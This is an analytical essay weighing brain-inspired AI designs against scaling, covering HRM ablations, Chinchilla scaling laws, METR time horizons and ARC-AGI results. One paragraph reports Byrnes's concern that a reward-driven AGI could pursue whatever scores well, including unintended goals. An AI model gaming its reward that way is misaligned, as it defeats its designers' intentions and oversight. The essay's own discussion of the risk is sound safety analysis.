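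The manifesto appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, so its remarks about language models' weak grasp of cause and effect are about systems that are long out of date. Models without bodies have since become very good at programming and mathematics. This is evidence against the claim that AI needs animal-level movement before it can think abstractly, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that roboticists have a lot to learn from animals.

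In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter standard. A model would have to match an animal's behaviour, and its internal activity would have to resemble the animal's as closely as one individual's brain activity resembles another's. This is a sensible test for a theory of the brain but too strict for AGI, since a machine could be generally intelligent and work quite differently inside.

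### Cortical columns

Jeff Hawkins, who signed the manifesto, led the work on Hierarchical Temporal Memory, the sequence-learning program based on a layer of the neocortex. His later theory starts from the cortical column, a small cylinder of tissue spanning the depth of the neocortex. A human has perhaps 150,000 columns, and they look much alike whether they deal with touch, sight or language. Hawkins infers that they all run the same learning algorithm.

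In his theory each column learns its own models of whole objects by storing each sensation with its location on the object. The columns then vote on what the object is. A person who touches a mug in the dark with one fingertip has to move the finger around before recognising it, but someone who grasps it with a whole hand can recognise it at once, because "mug" is the only candidate that all the fingers' columns share.

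Supporters of scaling also believe that one general learning algorithm can handle almost anything, and they think they already have it, so Hawkins needs to show that the column's algorithm is better. The programs that follow his theory have mostly recognised objects in simulated environments, which is a long way from general intelligence.

### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the more important division is between the parts of the brain that learn and the parts that evolution wired in advance. He explains this in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, last revised in January 2026. More than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, belongs to what he calls the learning subsystem. It starts with no useful content, like a neural network with random parameters, and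 learns during the animal's life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. It supplies the innate rewards and punishments that determine what the animal learns to want.

Genes can't specify which neurons in a particular person's cortex will come to represent spiders, so how could a hardwired circuit make that person afraid of them? Byrnes proposes that part of the learning subsystem learns to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. A crude innate circuit might respond to anything small that scuttles. After a few such reactions, the learned predictor associates them with whatever the cortex was representing at the time, and eventually the word "spider" is enough to cause alarm.

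In *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished*, Byrnes compares the safety-relevant features of brain-like AGI to those of an existing type of reinforcement learning, "actor-critic" with a model of the world. One part chooses actions, another estimates how good they are, and the model predicts their consequences. He also argues that building a brain-like AGI would take far less knowledge than understanding the brain completely. Similarly, an engineer can train an image-recognition network without being able to explain everything inside it.

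Adam Marblestone, the head of Convergent Research, has a related view. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had built many specialised cost functions (measures of error that learning tries to reduce), which train different parts of the cortex. He returns to the idea in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* and endorses Byrnes's version of it. His interview with Dwarkesh Patel opens with the claim that the brain's secret is its reward functions, not its architecture. If so, people who imitate the layout of the cortex are copying the wrong thing and would do better to find out which reward functions evolution produced. Those would be in the smaller, hardwired part of the brain, where a connectome might help to reveal them.

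The weak point is the assumption that the learning subsystem begins empty. Zador and colleagues (Marblestone among them) stress that animals are born with most of the skills they need or acquire them very quickly, rather than through training from scratch. Byrnes can attribute a newborn foal's ability to walk to its brainstem. But if evolution also built useful knowledge into the cortex, copying only the rewards would leave out much of what makes animals learn so fast.

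This choice of what to copy matters for safety. A language model first learns to predict what people write, so it acquires human concepts and habits before it is rewarded for achieving a goal. A learner driven only by rewards starts without these and may pursue whatever scores well, including things its designers never imagined. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would have an explicit reward function and that nobody yet knows how to design a safe one. He says that humans also learn from rewards, but that evolution gave them innate drives that make most of them care about other people, and no one can currently write those drives as code. The contrast between the routes is only partial, because human writing contains plenty of deceit and companies now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which could weaken the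 patterns a model learned from text.

### Predicting meanings instead of pixels

LeCun thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and he wants machines to learn how the world works mainly by watching it. The obvious method, training a network to predict every pixel of the next video frame, wastes computation because most of a frame is unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

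His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into an abstract summary, a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, uses that summary to predict the summary of the hidden part. Training reduces the difference between the predicted summary and the real one, so the system can ignore the leaves and keep track of the car passing behind them. If the encoder gave every video the same summary, every prediction would be perfect without the system learning anything about the videos, so designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

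Meta's researchers tested the design on a large scale in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then added less than 62 hours of robot video so that it could also predict the effects of a robot's actions. To plan, the system takes a picture of the desired result, uses its internal model to predict the outcomes of possible actions, and chooses the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up objects and put them down, without training in those laboratories or on that task. The system also predicted what a person in a kitchen video would do next better than earlier specialised models did, although the right action was among its top five predictions only about 40 per cent of the time.

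Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, and the result is good evidence that predicting summaries works. The evidence for a link to neuroscience is weaker. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes part of V-JEPA 2's success to scaling up its training. That training used a million hours of video, which is about 114 years of continuous viewing and more than any infant needs.

### Spiking language models

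Other designers have made language models themselves more brain-like. One approach replaces the usual artificial units, which compute a number at every step, with spiking units that mostly stay silent. In 2025 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a family of language models with spiking units. The models process very long documents much faster than standard ones. But the team built them by converting an ordinary language model that a company had already pretrained, so their knowledge came from conventional training and the spikes added only efficiency.

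The company Pathway took a different approach with its Dragon Hatchling, a network of locally interacting units whose connections strengthen when the units they join are active together, as synapses are thought to do. Pathway trained it from scratch and reported that it matched GPT-2-type models, a 2019 design, at sizes of up to a billion parameters. This shows that a more brain-like network can learn language, but matching an old design at a small size gives no reason yet to expect that such a network would learn it better.

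### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

For most of these programmes, it is hard to say how much the brain-inspired part contributes. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is an exception because an outside group analysed its components to find out. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Guan Wang, Jin Li and colleagues based the design on the observation that higher areas of the cortex work on slower timescales than lower ones and guide them through feedback.

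HRM has two small networks. The fast one works on the details of a problem for several steps while the slow one stays fixed. The slow one then uses the result to update itself once and gives the fast one a fresh starting point. Networks that repeatedly feed their output back into themselves tend to settle early, after which further steps change nothing. The resets are supposed to prevent this. With N cycles of T steps each, HRM should get N × T useful steps of computation, where an ordinary network of this sort might stall within the first T. Both networks run inside an outer loop. In each round, the model produces an answer, then either stops or starts another round from where it left off. During training, it receives a correction after every round.

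The main test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM has only 27 million parameters and had no pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 examples and reported a score of 40.3 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both much larger models. HRM also found the shortest path through large mazes, on which the language models scored zero. Its near-perfect score on difficult Sudoku puzzles is less striking, because the version of the dataset they name for that score contains about 3.8 million training examples, not the 1,000 mentioned in their introduction.

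Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with a mouse's cortex, where higher areas use more varied patterns of activity than lower areas, by a ratio of about 2.25 on a standard measure. In the trained HRM, the slow network's activity was more varied than the fast one's by a ratio of about 2.98, while an untrained copy showed almost no difference. They suggested that HRM had come to follow a basic principle of how brains are organised, but conceded that the evidence was only correlational.

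The foundation that runs the benchmark then tested HRM on puzzles that are not public. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives its score there as 32 per cent, which the foundation considered impressive for such a small model, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its researchers also carried out an ablation, in which they removed or replaced one part of the system at a time and measured the effect:

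- When they replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, and left everything else alone, the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain some of that gap.
- The outer loop made a large difference. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.
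- When they trained HRM only on the examples from the puzzles it would later face, and left out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the full version. So most of its ability came from fitting those particular puzzles, and little from general skill at puzzles.

HRM also identifies each puzzle by a label it learns in training. It can't attempt a puzzle whose label it has never seen, so it isn't a general reasoner.

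Later work pointed the same way. The Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler successor, applies one small network over and over. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with only 7 million parameters. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise credits the gains to repetition more than to hierarchy. (Small does not mean cheap, however. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a network which runs many times needs far more computation than its size suggests.)

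Defenders of brain-inspired AI could reply that repetition is also a principle of the brain, and Wang and colleagues list feedback loops among their inspirations. But ARC Prize points out that engineers had already built a similar loop into an earlier design, the Universal Transformer. The distinctive part of HRM, which resembled the mouse brain, contributed little. This is also a reason to be cautious about using convergence as a guide, because a network can share a feature with the brain without that feature contributing much to the network's performance.

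### The working example and the aeroplane

Borrowing and emulation share one basic argument, that the brain already works. Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, call the brain "the only existing proof" that general intelligence is possible. If engineers are stuck on a problem that brains solve, such as learning from a few examples, they know a solution exists and can study it. Feather and colleagues add that the brain needn't be the upper limit of intelligence.

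The standard reply is an analogy with flight. Birds proved that flight was possible, but aeroplanes don't flap their wings. *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People*, a lecture from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, quotes the version in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which people succeeded in flying when they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics instead.

The analogy is good but incomplete. Engineers learned from aerodynamics that the shape of a bird's wing mattered and that they could ignore the feathers. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, so they can't be sure that the features of the brain they have left out are unimportant. The lack of a theory seems like a reason to keep studying the brain, but it also makes the brain harder to learn from. Gershman argues that researchers can't simply read principles off recordings of neurons,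 because they have to know what kind of structure to look for, and that knowledge has usually come from engineering, statistics or physics. For example, neuroscientists recognised the TD error in dopamine neurons because computer scientists had already written down the equation.

Zador and colleagues partly agree. They say the greatest challenge is to work out which details of the brain matter for AI. They attribute the decades between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and practical convolutional networks to a shortage of people who know both neuroscience and AI. Training more such people would probably help, but the field would still need a theory.

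Brain research could still supply a missing piece of AGI but, judging by the record so far, is unlikely to supply the whole design. Engineers have done best when they borrowed loosely from the brain and were free to change what they borrowed, and they already had several of the ideas supposedly taken from it. The best evidence for this approach would be a mechanism that someone first found in the brain, then built into a machine, and then showed by ablation that the machine depended on. Byrnes and Marblestone's proposal could provide such a case if neuroscientists work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem compute rewards.

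## Why might scaling existing methods be enough?

The best-known case for scaling draws on the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of computation have proved the most effective by a large margin.

### The Bitter Lesson

One of his examples is chess, where the computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 searched through enormous numbers of possible moves on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to program in human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was not how people played. Large-scale search succeeded in Go 20 years later, although the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical programs that did a lot of calculation beat programs built on knowledge of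 words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer-vision researchers once wrote programs to search for edges and cylinders, then dropped them for neural networks that learn what to look for.

Sutton explains this pattern by the falling price of computation. During a single research project, the amount of available computation hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is the easiest way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes available, and the hand-built knowledge gets in the way of methods that could use it. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep improving as computation grows. He warns that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". In his view, the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should build in only the methods that can discover them.

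This warning applies more to cognitive architectures than to neuroscience. Sutton objects to building ideas about space or objects into a system, but a designer could still borrow a way of learning from the brain. The vision systems he praises use convolution, which began with research on the visual cortex of cats.

Language models don't fit the lesson perfectly either. Sutton wanted machines that can discover things as people do, rather than machines that contain what people have already discovered, and pretraining on human text gives language models many of those existing discoveries. His examples also all have a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence, so they are weaker evidence about work where people disagree about what a good result is. And even if computation always beats hand-built knowledge, a particular method might need more computation than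 anyone could pay for to reach general intelligence.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law puts numbers on the benefit of more computation. The most influential one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

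L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text. For each token (a word or part of a word), take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text, so lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
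- E is 1.69, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is completely predictable.
- A is 406.4 and B is 410.7. They set the size of the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. The exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, set how fast the penalties shrink as N and D grow.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. The table gives an example that starts from the size of Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their predictions.

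| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times as many of each |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Increasing computation a hundredfold halves the part of the loss that training can reduce, from about 0.25 to 0.12. That means the probability the model typically gives to the right token rises from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent, while a perfect predictor would reach 18.5. The improvement is predictable, but halving the reducible part again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in computation.

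The formula also helps developers decide how to divide computation between model size and training data. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens of training data, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same computation to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times the data, and it outperformed Gopher. Developers had previously followed a 2020 law by Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using most of any extra computation to increase model size. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing size and data in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter.

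Their published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors of the runs instead of summing them, and that the original paper had rounded an exponent too much. With the corrected constants, the loss in the example falls from about 1.97 to 1.89, and the reducible part still shrinks by a little more than half. The correction also removed a contradiction between the original constants, which implied about 70 tokens per parameter, and the paper's own figure of 20.

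Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the sizes of the original Chinchilla models were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent. On every interpretation, though, the ratio that gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute stayed near 20 tokens of text per parameter. Developers often train small models on far more text than this, because small models are cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

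### From loss to abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't indicate which abilities a model will have. It could fall because the model has become better at guessing names and set phrases. A new ability to follow a proof might barely change the loss, because few tokens depend on that ability.

Chinchilla's results illustrate the difficulty of predicting particular abilities from loss. The model predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 collections that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, including one of mathematics, so the losses alone would suggest that it was better at mathematics. It also averaged more than 7 percentage points higher on exams in 57 subjects. But it did worse than Gopher in four of those subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, where it scored 32 per cent to Gopher's 37. The exams are short, so some of this may be chance.

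Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, are more optimistic in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They consider scaling laws highly predictive of how capabilities improve, at least over a limited range, though they acknowledge that simple laws sometimes break down. Either way, a smooth loss curve can't show that further scaling would produce AGI, so the case for scaling has to rest on tests of what models can do.

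### How "existing methods" came to mean more

In 2022, scaling a language model mostly meant pretraining a bigger one on more text. Developers have since found other uses for computation, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the amount of training no longer depends on how many people are available to grade the model's answers.

Developers also use more computation when running the model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of its input, so it can build on partial results and sometimes catch its mistakes. It can then use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one without being a larger model. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

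In an agent, a program called a scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line. The scaffold carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the task is finished.

These additions coincided with faster progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that reasoning models made a one-off jump on three measures of capability and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at run time and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so the data can't show how much each contributed.

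Supporters of scaling can reasonably claim this as a success. All these additions turn extra computation into better performance, and Sutton had recommended search and learning in general rather than pretraining specifically. Reinforcement learning was already decades old, and engineers applied it to language models without needing a new discovery about the brain.

Sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, see this as a concession that pretraining was not enough. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says that much of the recent advance probably came from symbolic tools placed around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that verify its output. He counts this as support for neurosymbolic AI. Transformer quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and thinks the field has now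 returned to an age of research, with bigger computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

The narrow claim that bigger pretraining runs would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence has held up poorly, since the fastest progress came after developers added other methods. The broader claim that general methods keep improving with more computation has held up well, but it would be unfalsifiable if every new idea that uses a computer counted as scaling. To test it fairly, researchers would need to fix the list of methods now (pretraining, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, reasoning at run time and tool use) and see whether more computation spent on those is enough.

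### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress in agents is the 50 per cent time horizon, which the non-profit organisation METR introduced in its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, so an agent with a two-hour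 horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for the first five models below. The last estimate comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

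| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

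The latest values are very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee notes that this makes it hard to tell whether the apparent acceleration is real. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so few tasks can separate the strongest models. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called the enlarged task set "nearly saturated", and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's graph therefore can't show whether the trend continued through the rest of 2026.

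Success half the time is also a low standard for most work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at that standard, but only 27 minutes when METR required 80 per cent success. METR replies that the horizons at both levels have grown at similar rates, which supports the trend but doesn't make the systems reliable.

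Another objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences that METR itself lists: a program can score every task, nobody else is involved, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also argues that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. METR agrees that agents do worse on messier tasks. It adds that its human experts, like new hires, probably take longer than someone who already knows the project.

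In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam checks the benchmark against figures that companies have begun to publish from their own work. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap arises because METR times general programmers, and a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times.

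A constant gap would only delay the trend by a few doublings. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. This is the best evidence against reading METR's graph as a forecast of useful work, but it covers only a few months, and the researchers chose which tasks to hand over. If they gave the AI harder work as it improved, its success rate would understate its progress.

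### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more than software. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes it as a single score that combines 37 benchmarks. Researchers can use it to compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use reasoning. Epoch AI dates the change of pace to about April 2024. The points have no natural meaning, but Naam reports that a rise of five points has corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. On that basis, the horizon would double about every four months at 14 points a year and every ten months at 6.

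The index is a better guide to late 2026 than the time horizon, because it hasn't run out of hard questions as the time horizon has. But it consists of gradable tests, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on gradable tasks, so the score could rise faster than general ability.

### How much of the progress comes from computation?

Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and investment in hardware by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the past decade. Together, these increases have let developers expand the computation in the largest training runs about fourfold each year.

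Better algorithms have also reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, by a factor of three a year on older estimates and about six on a newer one. Multiplying the lower figure by the growth in hardware and investment (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) gives about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. They call the total "effective compute", meaning the computation needed for the same results without better algorithms.

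Because these rates multiply, credit should be divided in proportion to their logarithms. If computation grows fourfold a year, algorithms account for about 44 per cent of the growth in effective compute at the lower rate and 56 per cent at the higher one. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60 to 80 per cent for their share of overall progress. About half seems a reasonable estimate, so progress would have been much slower with more computation alone.

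In one competition, volunteers try to train a language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Most of the effort went into ideas that didn't work. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute efficiency gains across the field mainly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. This gives the case for scaling some support, since the new ideas have mostly refined existing methods. Progress in algorithms also depends on computation, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

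METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't check this. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increases in spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

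### How long can scaling go on?

At a fourfold increase per year, the hundredfold increase in the worked example takes about 3.3 years. Whether developers can keep up that rate depends on data, power, chips and money.

Text is the most obvious shortage. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should have about 292 trillion tokens of training data, roughly 200 times what Chinchilla had. If computation grows fourfold a year from Chinchilla's level in 2022, there will be enough to train such a model in about 2029. Chinchilla's developers had already gone through Wikipedia more than three times, and their scaling law assumes text the model hasn't seen before. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate while acting in simulations and the real world. Reinforcement learning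 already does this for code and mathematics, but good practice tasks then become the shortage, and they are harder to write for work that no program can mark.

The power available for training depends on how much generating capacity can be built. Suppose that chips become more energy-efficient at the same 1.5-fold rate at which computation gets cheaper. A training run that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would have to draw 40 to 50 gigawatts four years later to stay on trend, which is more than Britain uses on average. Developers could train for longer or spread a run across several sites, but not indefinitely. The supply of chips would also have to grow at a similar pace, unless companies diverted chips from running models for customers.

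Money is likely to be the tightest limit. If investment keeps growing 2.5 times a year, a developer that needs $1 billion of hardware today would need almost $100 billion in five years. If investment stopped growing and only the price of computation improved, a hundredfold increase in computation would take more than 11 years instead of 3.3. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow about 4.5 times a year instead of 11, or roughly 60 per cent of the present pace on a logarithmic scale.

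A slowdown could also come before any of these limits is reached. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts one in 2026 or 2027. When reinforcement learning used only a small part of the computing budget, developers could increase it many times over without building anything. Once it takes a sizeable share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Todd also warns that a recent jump in performance may reflect an unusually large increase in training computation that developers can't repeat. Epoch's index is still rising in a straight line, with no such slowdown yet.

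Infobae reports that METR, in the newest assessment, saw no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but that METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review and has no confidence in the conclusion. Genewein and colleagues think the present pace might continue until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000, but they consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then. Investors' decisions will probably determine whether scaling continues before physical limits do, because investors have to decide each year whether the last increase in computation brought enough improvement to justify paying for a larger one.

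## What do scaled systems still lack, and must the remedy come from the brain?

People who doubt that scaling will be enough usually point to things humans do better than language models, mainly learning from little data, continuing to learn after training, running on little energy, understanding the physical world and having new ideas. Demis Hassabis named several of these gaps at Davos in January 2026, although his own company scales language models. He called current systems "nowhere near" AGI (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

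### Learning from little data

A child hears roughly 100 million words while growing up, whereas developers train the largest language models on tens of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion words, gets about 150,000 times as much language as the child. Its sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill, looks very poor by comparison.

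Driving gives a similar ratio. Transformer notes that learner drivers in Florida must complete 50 hours of supervised driving, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A learner averaging 30 miles an hour would drive 1,500 miles in those 50 hours, so Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far on real roads.

Both ratios exaggerate the gap. Much of Waymo's mileage comes from carrying passengers in cars that could already drive. A language model also learns far more from its text than a child does from conversation, including dozens of languages and a good deal of medicine and law. In the BabyLM competition, where researchers train small models on only 100 million words, the best models learn much of English grammar but little about the world.

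Children also learn from what they see and touch, so words are only a small part of their data. But children born blind learn to talk at close to the usual pace, so vision can't explain the whole difference.

### Did evolution do the brain's pretraining?

The best reply from supporters of scaling is that evolution shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, which amounts to pretraining. On this view, critics should compare what a child learns with what a trained model can learn from a few new examples, and leave the model's pretraining out of the comparison.

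One objection is that the genome is too small to pass on much learned knowledge. Its roughly 3 billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes. Even Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 200 times as much. A human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has about one bit for every 16,000 of them, and some of those bits have to encode the rest of the body.

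This is not quite decisive, because 750 megabytes can hold some knowledge. The 1.5 billion parameters of the language model GPT-2 would just fit at four bits each. But the part of the genome that makes humans unusual is much smaller. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters, or roughly 9 megabytes, plus a few million places where one species has extra letters. Most of the single-letter differences probably have no effect. Chimpanzees don't learn to talk however much speech they hear, so whatever allows children to learn must fit mostly into those 9 megabytes.

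So evolution can't have given the brain anything like the contents of a pretrained language model. It could have supplied a good learning algorithm, a useful initial layout and a set of innate rewards, all of which take up little room in the genome. Steven Byrnes and Adam Marblestone think the rewards are the important part. Evolution would then be more like designing a training method than like the training itself.

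In a related argument, Ilya Sutskever says evolution might explain why people are so good at seeing and walking, but not why they also learn algebra and programming from little data. Those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He infers that humans have a better general method of learning. The inference isn't conclusive, since algebra may reuse older abilities, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who explains human learning entirely by inherited knowledge.

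This is one reason Sutskever thinks AI has returned to an "age of research". He draws his evidence from humans but doesn't propose copying them. He wants researchers with large computers to find a method that generalises as well as people do, and he has said little in public about what that method might be.

Some proposals do not draw on biology. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a team of specialised AI agents needs far less data than one large model. If a single model must learn a problem with D independent features from examples spread over every combination of them, its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D), where N is the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes 2^D times as much data, or about a million times as much with 20 features. If a router can split the problem into parts with five features each, halving the error takes only 32 times as much.

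The proof assumes a router that sends each task to the right specialist, but routing correctly may be much of the difficulty. It also assumes that the single model can't learn that the problem has parts, though large networks probably can to some extent.

### What ARC-AGI measures

The dispute about sample efficiency has its own benchmark, ARC-AGI. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 with a definition of intelligence, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". By this definition, a program that plays chess very well after a billion practice games may not be very intelligent. To compare two learners fairly, a test has to limit both their practice and the knowledge they start with.

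Chollet therefore used coloured-grid puzzles that require only what developmental psychologists believe young children already have, such as a sense of objects, small numbers, simple geometry and other beings' goals. The solver has two attempts at each puzzle and must get every cell of the answer right (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026). Official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the internet.

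| Version | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2019 | Below 20 per cent until 2024 | 55.5 per cent in the 2024 competition; over 96 per cent for Gemini 3 Deep Think by February 2026 |
| 2 | March 2025 | Single digits | 24 per cent in the 2025 competition; 84.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Deep Think by February 2026 |
| 3 | March 2026 | 0.37 per cent | 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 by July 2026; 62.7 or 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

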